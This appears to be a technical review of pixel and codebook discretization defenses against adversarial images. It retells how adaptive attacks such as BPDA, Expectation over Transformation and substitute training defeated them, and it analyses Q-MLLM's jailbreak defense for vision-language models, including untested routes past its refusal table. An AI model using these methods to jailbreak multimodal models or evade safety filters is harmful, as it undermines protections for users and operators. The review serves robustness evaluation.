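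Random noise allows a different kind of guarantee. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to the image before rounding each pixel. Suppose there are two levels and a pixel lies 4 units below the boundary. Without noise, raising the pixel by 8 units always changes its rounded value. With noise of standard deviation 32, the same increase raises its chance of rounding up only from about 45% to 55%.

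Zhang proves that randomized discretization makes the distribution of rounded images from the attacked input more similar to the distribution from the original. Zhang uses this to derive a lower bound on any classifier's accuracy against any attack within the per-pixel budget. If the noise is independent for each pixel, the remaining differences add up across the image, so a change that barely matters for one pixel can matter when the attacker changes all of them.

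### The distance to the next codeword

Chen and colleagues note that their argument also applies to defenses that replace patches of pixels. The same geometry applies to a codebook inside a vision-language model, where the model replaces each patch vector h with its nearest codeword, e₁. To change that codeword, an attacker has to move h far enough that another codeword, e₂, is closer.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give the exact distance for classifiers that label an input according to the closest stored example, which is the comparison a vector quantizer makes. The points equally far from e₁ and e₂ form a flat boundary at right angles to the line between them. The distance from h to that boundary is

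margin = (‖h − e₂‖² − ‖h − e₁‖²) / (2‖e₂ − e₁‖)

If h = (1.5, 0), e₁ = (0, 0) and e₂ = (4, 0), the squared distances from h are 2.25 to e₁ and 6.25 to e₂, so the margin is (6.25 − 2.25)/8 = 0.5. If an attacker moves h by 0.6 to (2.1, 0), the quantizer's output jumps from (0, 0) to (4, 0), so the language model receives a change of 4. If the codebook has more entries, the same formula gives a margin for each entry other than e₁, and the smallest margin is how far h can move in any direction before its code might change.

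The triangle inequality used in the image certificate gives a more conservative estimate, equal to half the difference between the two distances. For h = (1.5, 3) that estimate is about 0.28, while the exact margin is still 0.5. If the budget limits each coordinate separately instead of the Euclidean distance, Voráček and Hein replace ‖e₂ − e₁‖ in the denominator with the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates. This never increases the margin, because the attacker can now use the full budget in every coordinate at once.

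Zhao and colleagues argue that Q-MLLM's quantizer neutralizes perturbations by mapping them into a finite codebook. The margin formula supports this only for perturbations that don't move any vector across a boundary. But Q-MLLM's training includes a commitment loss that pulls vectors towards their codewords. A vector exactly on its codeword has a margin of half the distance to the nearest other codeword, so the loss can help if the codewords stay far apart.

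### How the encoder uses up the margin

The attacker's budget applies to pixels, while the margin applies to the encoder's output vectors. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if the encoder can enlarge a change by at most a factor L (its Lipschitz constant), then a margin of m after the encoder guarantees safety against input changes of up to m/L.

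In the example above, the margin was 0.5. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. If L is 10, the vector moves by at most 0.31 and keeps its code. If L is 50, it may move by as much as 1.57, so the guarantee no longer holds. For this margin and budget, the guarantee holds only when L is below about 16.

A network can exceed that limit even if it gives very little weight to each pixel. For example, one output might add up all 338,688 color values of a LLaVA-1.5 image, each multiplied by either 0.0001 or −0.0001. If an attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the output, no single change is conspicuous, but the output rises by about 1.06, more than twice the margin.

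Khan and colleagues note that calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. They also note that the most stable possible network always gives the same output, which makes it useless. Their approach penalizes the encoder during training whenever random noise in the input moves its output too far. On MNIST, a model trained this way kept about 52.9% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.20, while all the models without the penalty essentially collapsed. The researchers describe this robustness as empirical because random samples can't guarantee that the limit holds everywhere.

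*Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports the same problem in networks that round their internal values to save computation. With at least 5 bits per value, these networks were as accurate as full-precision ones on clean images but did significantly worse under attack. The paper attributes this to amplification, in which a small change to the image grows as it passes through the layers until it pushes internal values into different rounding intervals.

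Bhagwatkar and colleagues give direct evidence that the encoder matters for image codebooks too. They attacked TiTok, a discrete tokenizer that turns an image into 128 codes from a list of 8,192, by pushing its encoder's output as far as possible from the original. At a budget of 4/255, successful attacks on one classifier built on TiTok changed an average of 127.0 of the 128 codes. Unsuccessful attacks changed an average of 126.0, so changing the codes is not always enough to change the classifier's answer.

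They then adversarially trained the encoder with a budget of 8/255 and left the codebook's entries and capacity unchanged. The same kind of attack at 4/255 now changed none of the codes on average, so the improvement must have come from the encoder. Q-MLLM's pretraining, by contrast, freezes the vision encoder, and none of its loss terms limits how much the encoder and projection amplify pixel changes.

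### How much information gets through

A codebook also limits how much information about an image the language model can receive. With a patch codebook of 16,000 entries, Q-MLLM's 576 visual tokens can carry at most

576 · log₂(16,000) ≈ 8,044 bits

The original 336 by 336 pixel image takes up 338,688 · 8 bits, or about 2.7 million. The codebook removes more than 99.7% of this raw capacity and leaves about one kilobyte.

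One participant in an online discussion of image attacks suggested that defense would be fairly easy if each image were only about 1 kB, because strong compression could remove details people don't notice while keeping what a chatbot needs to answer most questions. This is somewhat plausible, since smaller images give the attacker fewer possible inputs to choose from, and two-level rounding does work well on MNIST.

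However, a jailbreak can take up much less than a kilobyte. GCG's suffixes were only about 20 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries such a suffix carries

20 · log₂(32,000) ≈ 299 bits

This is about 37 bytes, so Q-MLLM's visual tokens can hold nearly 27 times as much information. A limit of 1 kB is therefore too large to rule out a jailbreak by size alone. The comparison doesn't prove that Q-MLLM is vulnerable, because an image attacker has to find pixels that produce the desired codes, whereas someone writing a text suffix can choose any tokens. The codes also may not affect the model as words do.

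TiTok uses a still smaller channel, representing an image with 128 codes of 13 bits each, or 208 bytes in total, about one-fifth of the proposed limit. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a classifier that used these codes on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% without an attack to 2.6% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0% at 4/255. The small representation therefore gave the classifier almost no protection against changes of 2/255, though getting a harmful request answered may be harder than causing a wrong label.

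To certify a model like Q-MLLM, a designer would have to show either that no code can change within the budget or that the language model still refuses for every reachable combination of codes. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 2³⁰ combinations per image, or about a billion. Even if each vulnerable position could switch between only two codes, 30 vulnerable positions out of 576 would reach that limit, and checking each combination would require running a large language model instead of a small digit classifier.

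## Pixel discretization defenses and the adaptive attacks that tested them

The main evidence for a defense without a certificate is that attacks on it have failed, so the evidence is only as strong as those attacks. In 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed discretizing images before they reach a classifier and reported much higher accuracy under attack. Others soon retested these defenses with attacks designed for them. The retests show how an attacker can work around a quantizer's lack of a useful gradient, and how much robustness rounding provides against an attacker who does.

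### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that the surplus gives attackers room to work. They removed some of it with operations they called squeezers, the simplest of which reduces color depth. To squeeze a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, they compute

round(x · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

Three bits give eight levels, so a value of 0.40 becomes round(2.8)/7 = 3/7, or about 0.43. With 1 bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. Another squeezer, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes isolated specks.

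Xu and colleagues first tested the squeezers on images from eleven existing attacks that did not take squeezing into account. On MNIST's handwritten digits, 1-bit rounding raised average accuracy on the attacked images from 13.00% to 62.70%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.1 percentage points. Rounding to 4 bits raised average accuracy under attack from 2.27% to 44.82% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and from 2.78% to 52.11% on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

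Oddly, a simple attack in these averages did more damage than a more advanced one. On 4-bit CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 69% to 74% under an advanced attack that searches for the smallest possible per-pixel change, but only 21% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The likely reason is that the advanced attack makes changes so small that rounding can undo them. Xu and colleagues suspected this when they found that their detector also missed more of the cruder attacks. Accuracy against the advanced attack was therefore high partly because its changes were small, and an attacker can easily make larger ones.

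They did not recommend rounding as a defense on its own. They pointed out that an attacker facing a 1-bit squeezer could submit an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly gray to a person, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

Xu and colleagues proposed a detector that runs the classifier on the original image and on squeezed versions of it, then adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.2 and 0.8 for the squeezed image, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold, which they set so that it would reject about 5% of ordinary images. With the best combination of squeezers for each dataset, it caught 98.15% of successful attack images on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94%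 on ImageNet.

Within months, He, Wei and colleagues attacked both the rounding and the detector in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). To get gradients, they ran their optimizer on the classifier without the rounding. After each optimizer step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the defended classifier mislabeled it. They repeated this from random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

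Adaptive attacks defeated rounding pixels to 1 bit on MNIST and to 3 bits on CIFAR-10 for every image tested. They also defeated the detectors built from this rounding and a median filter on every image. The table gives the average distortion, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
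| Rounding (1 bit / 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with rounding and median filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Spread evenly over all the values in an image, a distortion of 0.945 on CIFAR-10 is about 4/255 per value, compared with 1/255 for the undefended classifier. On MNIST, a distortion of 3.86 is about 35/255 per value, compared with 13/255. Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes, especially on MNIST, but did not stop the attack. Milder rounding on MNIST, to between 3 and 7 bits, made almost no difference to the distortion.

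To fool the detector, He and colleagues used gradients from the original image and the median-filtered version. They left the rounded version out of the gradient calculation but included it when they checked the score. On CIFAR-10, their attack images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unaltered photographs, so the detector would have rated the attack images as less suspicious.

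Fooling the CIFAR-10 detector also took less distortion than fooling rounding alone, which makes little sense if both figures are minimums. An adversarial image that evades the detector has nearly the same class probabilities before and after rounding, so it will almost always fool the rounding defense too. The 0.945 figure for rounding alone therefore probably overstates the distortion an attacker needs.

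In an appendix, He and colleagues tried an attack that searches only among rounded images. It keeps a probability for each allowed level of each pixel, samples an image from those probabilities, and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust them. This attack also succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 with 3 bits, the adversarial images were on average 2.32 from the originals. Rounding alone moved the originals by 2.27, so the set of rounded images still contained adversarial images almost as close to the originals as their rounded versions.

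### The dispute over the detector

Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They reran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack then succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when it had to produce the label the classifier rated least likely. They also objected that the attack didn't limit the change to each pixel, and that many of the resulting images looked obviously wrong. When they cut every change to at most 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1%.

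This 1% is the best result for a discretization defense in the whole exchange, but it is weak evidence because the test applied the 0.3 limit on pixel changes only after the attack had finished its search. The attack minimized the Euclidean length of the change, and in its successful images the most heavily altered pixel moved by 0.79 on average. Trimming such a change to 0.3 spoils what the optimizer found. A fair test would enforce the limit throughout the search, as projected gradient descent does.

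The 68% is also suspicious because an attacker who can change every pixel without limit could replace the image with an ordinary picture of a different digit, which the detector would accept about 96% of the time. The attack therefore missed many solutions.

Xu and colleagues then suggested making the rounding threshold random. When they drew the 1-bit threshold from a normal distribution around 0.5, the unlimited attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attack optimized against three thresholds at once raised it to 46.5%, but with still larger changes. They also noted that the adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per image, around 60 times as long as the standard one. Athalye and colleagues reject running time as a measure of robustness, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still produces the adversarial image.

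Xu and colleagues had not run the adaptive attack on color photographs because they lacked a suitable implementation of one of their filters. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the detectors on both datasets with Xu and colleagues' own models and thresholds. They used standard attacks but raised the confidence setting, which determines how far the wrong label's score must exceed all the others. On CIFAR-10, this raised one attack's success rate from 32% at a confidence of 10, the value in the original tests, to 96% at 50 and 100% at 70. Squeezing changes the scores too little to overturn a wrong label with a large lead, so the predictions before and after squeezing agree and the detector does not flag the input.

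An iterative version of the fast gradient sign method did even better on CIFAR-10, succeeding on every image with an average maximum pixel change of 0.070, or about 18/255. On MNIST the same method needed changes of 0.9, which Sharma and Chen concede are clearly visible. Their attacks therefore defeat the detector on photographs but don't show how well it works on MNIST at a budget of 0.3.

### Replacing patches with clean ones

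In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways to clean up an ImageNet photograph before classification. Two of them are forms of rounding. One reduces color depth to 3 bits, and the other, JPEG compression, rounds the strengths of the light-and-dark patterns that make up each small block of the image. Two others are cropping with rescaling and total variance minimization, which keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible.

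Guo and colleagues' fifth method, image quilting, is vector quantization applied to pixels, and it closely resembles the codebooks in newer multimodal models. It replaces each patch of 5 by 5 pixels with the most similar patch in a database of one million patches taken from clean images, then trims the overlaps to hide the seams. In some experiments, it picked randomly from the ten most similar patches instead. As they reasoned, the finished image contains only pixels that the attacker has not modified, but the attacker still influences which clean patches appear.

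The black-box tests used attack images prepared against an ordinary network and showed them to networks trained on transformed images. Quilting withstood 80% to 90% of these attacks. In the gray-box tests, the attacker had the weights of the network in use but didn't know that images were transformed before reaching it. Against attacks that changed an image by about 6% of its Euclidean length, the quilting network classified between 30.51% and 39.55% of images correctly, compared with 69.66% without an attack.

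Color-depth reduction and JPEG were weak defenses in the gray-box setting, even though the attacker ignored the rounding step. The gradient of the network alone was enough to produce changes that survived rounding. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and recommended total variance minimization and quilting because they have both properties. They left attacks designed specifically against the transformations to future work.

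### Computing a gradient through a quantizer

Athalye and colleagues carried out such attacks a few months later. They started with the straight-through estimator, the substitute gradient that designers of learned codebooks already use in training.

Suppose a quantizer g rounds a pixel value to the nearest multiple of 50. The attacker wants to raise the loss f(z) = z²/1000, where z is the rounded value, so the loss has slope f′(z) = z/500. The original pixel value is 118, and the attacker may change it by up to 8, in steps of 2.

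1. The quantizer rounds 118 to 100, and the loss is f(100) = 10.
2. By the chain rule, the true gradient is f′(100) · g′(118) = 0.2 · 0 = 0. An attacker who relies on it never moves.
3. The attacker notices that g(x) is always roughly equal to x, and that the function that returns x unchanged has a slope of 1. Putting 1 in place of g′ gives a gradient of 0.2 · 1 = 0.2. This is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel to 120.
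4. At 120, 122 and 124 the quantizer still returns 100 and the loss is still 10. The estimated gradient also stays at 0.2, so the attacker keeps going.
5. At 126 the pixel crosses the boundary at 125. The quantizer returns 150, and the loss jumps to 22.5.

For a whole image, the estimate is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient of the undefended network at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to update the unrounded image.

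The straight-through estimate can be wrong. The slope at 100 doesn't determine the loss at 150, and if the loss were lower there, step 5 would have hurt the attack. Athalye and colleagues report that these errors matter little when averaged over many iterations, though an attack may need more iterations than usual. The method also can't move a pixel further than the budget allows. Starting from 110, the attacker would reach only 118, and the quantizer would still return 100. The estimator therefore lets the attacker search for adversarial images again, but it doesn't remove any robustness that comes from a pixel's distance to the quantization boundary.

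Treating the quantizer as the identity function works only if its output resembles its input. Athalye and colleagues generalized the idea as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For any layer without a useful gradient, the attacker picks a differentiable function that behaves similarly. The attacker runs the real layer in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and uses the substitute's derivative in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. For the pixel above, the substitute could be a staircase with rounded corners, which is steep near 75 and 125 and nearly flat in between, so its gradient is largest for pixels close to a boundary.

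The forward pass should run the real layer, because an attacker who uses the identity function in both passes can stop too early. If the undefended network already made a mistake at a pixel value of 122, the attacker would stop there, although the defended network would still receive 100. An earlier attack by He and colleagues optimized in roughly this way, then checked each image for one that also worked after rounding. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer in both passes was many times less effective on some defenses and useless on others.

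Random defenses need one more technique, called Expectation over Transformation. If a defense applies a random transformation t, the attacker raises the average loss over many draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The attacker therefore samples several transformations at every step, computes a gradient for each, and moves in the average direction.

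Athalye and colleagues attacked the defenses of Guo and colleagues with BPDA, using the identity function as the approximation for color-depth reduction and JPEG. For total variance minimization and quilting, they combined BPDA with averaging over random draws. They limited the change to about 1% of the image's Euclidean norm, the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The strongest transformations had kept accuracy above 60% at that budget, but the new attacks reduced it to 0% and made the classifier assign every image a randomly chosen, incorrect target label.

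The two sets of figures are consistent because Guo and colleagues tested against an attacker who didn't know about the transformation. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may work better against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process. But a codebook of one million clean patches, with random selection, provided no measurable protection once the attacker took it into account.

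### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, changed the form of the input as well as its precision. A popular explanation of adversarial examples held that neural networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, so that many tiny changes add up. Thermometer encoding was meant to break that linearity. It replaces each pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, the codes for four pixel values are:

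| Pixel value | Code |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1111110000 |
| 0.69 | 1111110000 |
| 0.71 | 1111111000 |
| 0.25 | 1100000000 |

A higher value fills more of the scale, as in a thermometer. The network can weight each entry separately, so its response to a pixel doesn't have to be proportional to the pixel's value.

Gradient descent can't act directly on these codes, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack called Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.69 and the attacker has a budget of 0.031, the attacker can move the pixel anywhere from 0.659 to 0.721, which allows two possible codes, 1111110000 and 1111111000. LS-PGA gives each possible code a weight and feeds the network the weighted mix. If both weights start at one half, the seventh entry of the mix is 0.5. The gradient shows which weight to raise. After several rounds, the attack selects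 the code with the largest weight.

Buckman and colleagues also used LS-PGA for adversarial training. They reported that this combination raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result would have been a large advance over adversarial training on ordinary pixels.

Athalye and colleagues saw a warning sign in the designers' own results, where an attack with full access to the thermometer-encoded model was less effective than one made without using that model. The white-box attack left accuracy at about 80%, while adversarial images made for a different model, one with adversarial training but no thermometer encoding, reduced it to 67%.

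For their own attack, they used BPDA with the approximation

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the approximation gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers the real code. The approximation has slope 1 in the six nonzero entries and 0 in the others, so the pixel's estimated gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for those six. The forward pass still uses the real code.

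The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, in percent.

| Model | LS-PGA | Images transferred from another model | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50 | not reported | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 67 | 30 |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | not reported | 47 to 50 |

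Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy fell to 1% even at half the attack budget, so it was no more robust than an ordinary network. The adversarially trained version kept 30% accuracy, well below what adversarial training achieves on ordinary pixels.

Athalye and colleagues attribute this shortfall to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack that did not prepare the network for a stronger one. LS-PGA may have been weak because it replaces the encoding in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so it runs the network on mixtures of codes that never occur in use. The 30% result therefore doesn't prove that thermometer encoding itself is harmful. A network trained against the BPDA attack might have done as well as one trained on ordinary pixels, but these results don't suggest that it would have done better. Athalye and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10,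 so they did not re-test the smaller claim for MNIST.

### An attack that doesn't need the quantizer's gradient

BPDA requires an attacker to know about the quantizer and choose an approximation for it. The attack in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) requires neither. The attacker can only submit images and read the model's logits, the scores for each class before they are converted to probabilities.

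The attacker makes many copies of the images to be altered, adds random noise of different strengths, and records the target's logits for each noisy copy. The next step is to train an ordinary differentiable network, the substitute, to reproduce those logits by minimizing

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ (Zⱼ^target(xᵢ + rᵢ) − Zⱼ^sub(xᵢ + rᵢ))²

Here N is the number of noisy images, K the number of classes, rᵢ the noise added to image xᵢ, and Zⱼ the logit for class j. Finally, the attacker runs a standard gradient attack on the substitute and checks after each step whether the image also fools the target.

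The quantizer is flat almost everywhere, but adding random noise to its input makes its average output rise with the pixel value, which gives the substitute a slope to learn. In the one-pixel example, 118 always rounds to 100. If the attacker adds random noise of up to 16 in either direction, about 28% of the noisy values land above 125 and round to 150, so the average output is about 114. From 120, about 34% do, and the average is about 117. On an undefended MNIST classifier, the average distortion was 1.57 with a substitute trained on noisy copies, 3.10 with one trained without noise, and 1.25 for a white-box attack.

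Hashemi and colleagues applied this attack to the thermometer-encoded, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Athalye and colleagues' study. On the first 100 images that the model classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 96% to 99% with one substitute and on all 100 with four. Crafting an image with four substitutes took about 69 seconds.

Their 100% isn't comparable with the 30% accuracy that remained under BPDA, because they didn't impose a per-pixel budget. Their changes had an average Euclidean length of 2.79, while a per-pixel budget of 8/255 limits changes to a CIFAR-10 image to a length of about 1.74. The experiment does establish that an attacker can find fairly small adversarial changes without knowing that the model discretizes its input.

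They also ran two black-box attacks that defenders commonly use in evaluations. One of them, which trains a substitute model using only the target's final labels, succeeded on 1% of images at 8/255 and on 69% at 64/255, where the images were hard for people to recognize. A designer who relied on that attack at 8/255 would have concluded that the model was 99% robust, although a white-box attacker could reduce its accuracy to 30% at the same budget.

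Hashemi and colleagues also tested SafetyNet, a defense that discretizes values inside a network instead of pixels. It rounds the outputs of a late layer and passes the result to a separate detector of adversarial images, which is also hard to differentiate. The original code was not public, so they built their own version for MNIST with four rounding levels. They then trained two substitutes for the classifier and a third for the detector, all with raw pixels as input. The attack got past both the classifier and the detector on 98% of images, without any information about which layer SafetyNet rounded or where the levels lay.

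### Signs of gradient masking

Thermometer encoding and the transformations of Guo and colleagues were among nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, all accepted at the same machine learning conference, ICLR 2018. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), notes that this happened shortly after the conference had accepted the papers. Many of the designers had tried white-box attacks themselves, so Athalye and colleagues drew up a list of results that should make a designer suspect the attack instead of trusting the defense:

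- Attacks that take one step succeed more often than attacks that take many. An iterative attacker can take the same single step and then look for something better, so a worse result means that the search has become stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also use gradients. If the gradients make the attack worse, they are misleading. Thermometer encoding showed this sign, with 67% accuracy under transferred images and 80% under the white-box attack.
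- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit, the attacker can turn any image into a different one, so a solution always exists. The 68% that Xu and colleagues measured for their detector on MNIST is an example.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Blind guessing should not beat a search with useful directions.
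- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, and the larger budget adds many more, so success should rise significantly.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case of masking. Masking is easy to recognize in a quantizer, because its designer knows in advance that the true gradient is zero. Any gradient attack on a quantized model has to use a substitute for that gradient, and the results are hard to interpret unless the attacker reports which substitute was used.

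### What remained after the re-tests

| Defense | Designers' result | Re-test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing detector, MNIST | Caught 98.15% of successful attack images | He and colleagues fooled an earlier version on every image. Xu and colleagues measured 68% attack success with no limit, and 1% after trimming changes to 0.3 | Attacks need larger changes; robustness at 0.3 is unsettled |
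| Feature squeezing detector, CIFAR-10 | Caught 84.53% | Sharma and Chen reached 100% attack success with an average largest change of about 18/255 | No protection at that size of change |
| Color-depth reduction and JPEG, ImageNet | Weak when the attacker had the network's weights | Athalye and colleagues bypassed both with the identity function | No demonstrated protection |
| Strongest transformations of Guo and colleagues, ImageNet | Over 60% accuracy at a change of 1% of the image's length | Athalye and colleagues: 0% | Nothing at that budget |
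| Thermometer encoding alone, CIFAR-10 | 50% accuracy at 0.031 | Athalye and colleagues: 0% | Nothing at that budget |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | About 80% accuracy at 0.031 | Athalye and colleagues: 30% | Less than adversarial training alone |

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training is the only defense in the table that kept any robust accuracy on color photographs at a stated budget. Adversarial training was almost certainly responsible, since the encoding alone kept none and adversarial training alone kept more than the combination. Athalye and colleagues also attacked adversarial training on ordinary pixels and could not disprove its designers' claims.

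MNIST is an exception. Two-level rounding withstood Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack on most MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The model had only ordinary training, so adversarial training can't explain the result. Rounding works on these images because nearly all their pixels start far from the boundary between the two levels.

Xu and colleagues also combined 1-bit rounding with adversarial training on MNIST. At a budget of 0.4, the combination kept 94.21% accuracy, compared with 87.60% for rounding alone and 14.84% for adversarial training alone, which used a budget of only 0.3 during training. The attacks did not account for the rounding, so these figures are not evidence of adaptive robustness. They do fit the same explanation, because a change of 0.4 can't push a fully black or white pixel across a boundary at 0.5.

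The protection on MNIST depends on the images having pixel values far from the rounding boundary. In a classification test, the researcher supplies the original image and the attacker may only alter it slightly. Someone trying to jailbreak a vision-language model can usually choose the original image too, and could start from one whose values are already next to the rounding boundaries, like the gray image of 0.49s and 0.51s.

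## Learned codebooks as a defense: the designers' own tests

By 2026, discretization had returned as a defense for models that combine images and text, this time as a learned codebook inside the model. Q-MLLM, by Zhao and colleagues, is meant to stop jailbreaks of a chat model. DEFEAT combines a codebook with adversarial training to protect an image classifier built on CLIP. Their designers report large gains over earlier defenses.

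### How Q-MLLM works

Besides the 576 patch vectors, CLIP computes one vector that summarizes the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 discards this summary vector, but Q-MLLM, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, keeps it. A linear projection maps all 577 vectors into the language model's space. Q-MLLM then replaces each patch vector with the nearest entry in a patch codebook of 16,000 entries, and the summary vector with the nearest entry in a separate semantic codebook of 128 entries.

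The language model receives only the 576 rounded patch vectors. The system uses the rounded summary vector to look up in a table whether to refuse the image outright. To build the table, Zhao and colleagues ran 500 harmless images and 50 images from each of seven harmful categories, such as guns and pornography, through the model and recorded which codeword each image reached. The table marks a codeword as harmful if more than 60% of the images that reached it belong to one harmful category. For example, if 14 of the 20 images at a codeword show guns, the share is 70%, so the system will refuse every later image that reaches that codeword, before the language model processes it.

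Training has two stages. In the first, Zhao and colleagues freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train the projection and codebooks on about 558,000 image-caption pairs. They minimize

L = L_gen + 0.5 · (L_patch + L_cls) + 0.1 · ‖h̃ − H_caption‖²

L_gen is the usual captioning loss. The last term pulls the summary codeword h̃ towards the language model's own final-layer representation of the caption, so that the codeword reflects what the image shows. L_patch and L_cls are the losses for the two codebooks, and both have the form

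‖q(x) − sg[x]‖² + 0.25 · ‖x − sg[q(x)]‖²

Here q(x) is the codeword nearest to x, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that the bracketed quantity is treated as a constant when computing derivatives. The two terms measure the same distance, but the first moves the codeword towards the vector and the second moves the vector towards the codeword. If x is 1.5 and its codeword is 0, the loss is 2.25 + 0.25 · 2.25, or about 2.81, and the gradient on the codeword is four times as large as the gradient on the vector.

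In the second stage, they freeze the projection and codebooks and fine-tune the language model on 665,000 conversations about images. The defense adds little computing time. Pretraining took 15.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 14.8 for LLaVA-1.5, and the rounding adds about 5% to the time per answer.

### Results by attack

Zhao and colleagues ran two white-box attacks. The first, ImgJP, optimizes an image so that the model starts to comply with a harmful request, and they tested it with the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. The second, VAA, was developed by Qi and colleagues and maximizes the probability of derogatory sentences. Zhao's team tested it with 40 requests. They also tried two gradient-free attacks, FigStep, which puts the request into the picture as text, and MM-SafetyBench, which uses pictures that an image generator made from harmful prompts.

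The table gives defense success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. CAT trains the language model against perturbed embeddings before the model is connected to a vision encoder. MLLM-Protector and ETA check answers after the model generates them.

| Model or defense | ImgJP, 8/255 | ImgJP, 16/255 | ImgJP, no limit | VAA, no limit | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, undefended | 58.5 | 54.4 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
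| CAT | 99.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| MLLM-Protector | 97.1 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 83.4 |
| ETA | 96.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 84.1 |
| Q-MLLM, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| Q-MLLM, 8 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| InstructBLIP, undefended | 60.2 | 53.7 | 33.2 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 66.4 |
| InstructBLIP with Q-MLLM's quantizers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 87.8 |

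The ImgJP results are the most striking, because the attack never succeeded against any quantized model, even with no limit on pixel changes. The VAA column is less informative because it covers only 40 requests, so 97.5% means one failure and CAT's 95% means two.

The 7-billion-parameter Q-MLLM refused an average of 75.9% of toxic images across the seven categories, from 62.9% for insulting gestures to 92.3% for pornography. LLaVA-1.5 refused 1.0%. The attacker in this test only shows the model an unpleasant picture and asks for a description, so the lookup table accounts for most of the refusals, and rounding may contribute little. SafeCLIP, an earlier method by the same four researchers, classifies images with CLIP's original summary vector and refused 66.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement over SafeCLIP to the training that aligns the summary vector with captions.

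The toxic-image test is also static. Nobody altered a picture of a gun to move its summary vector to a harmless codeword, which an adaptive attacker would try first. Most harmful categories map mainly to one or two codewords, so most of the 128 codewords probably let an image through.

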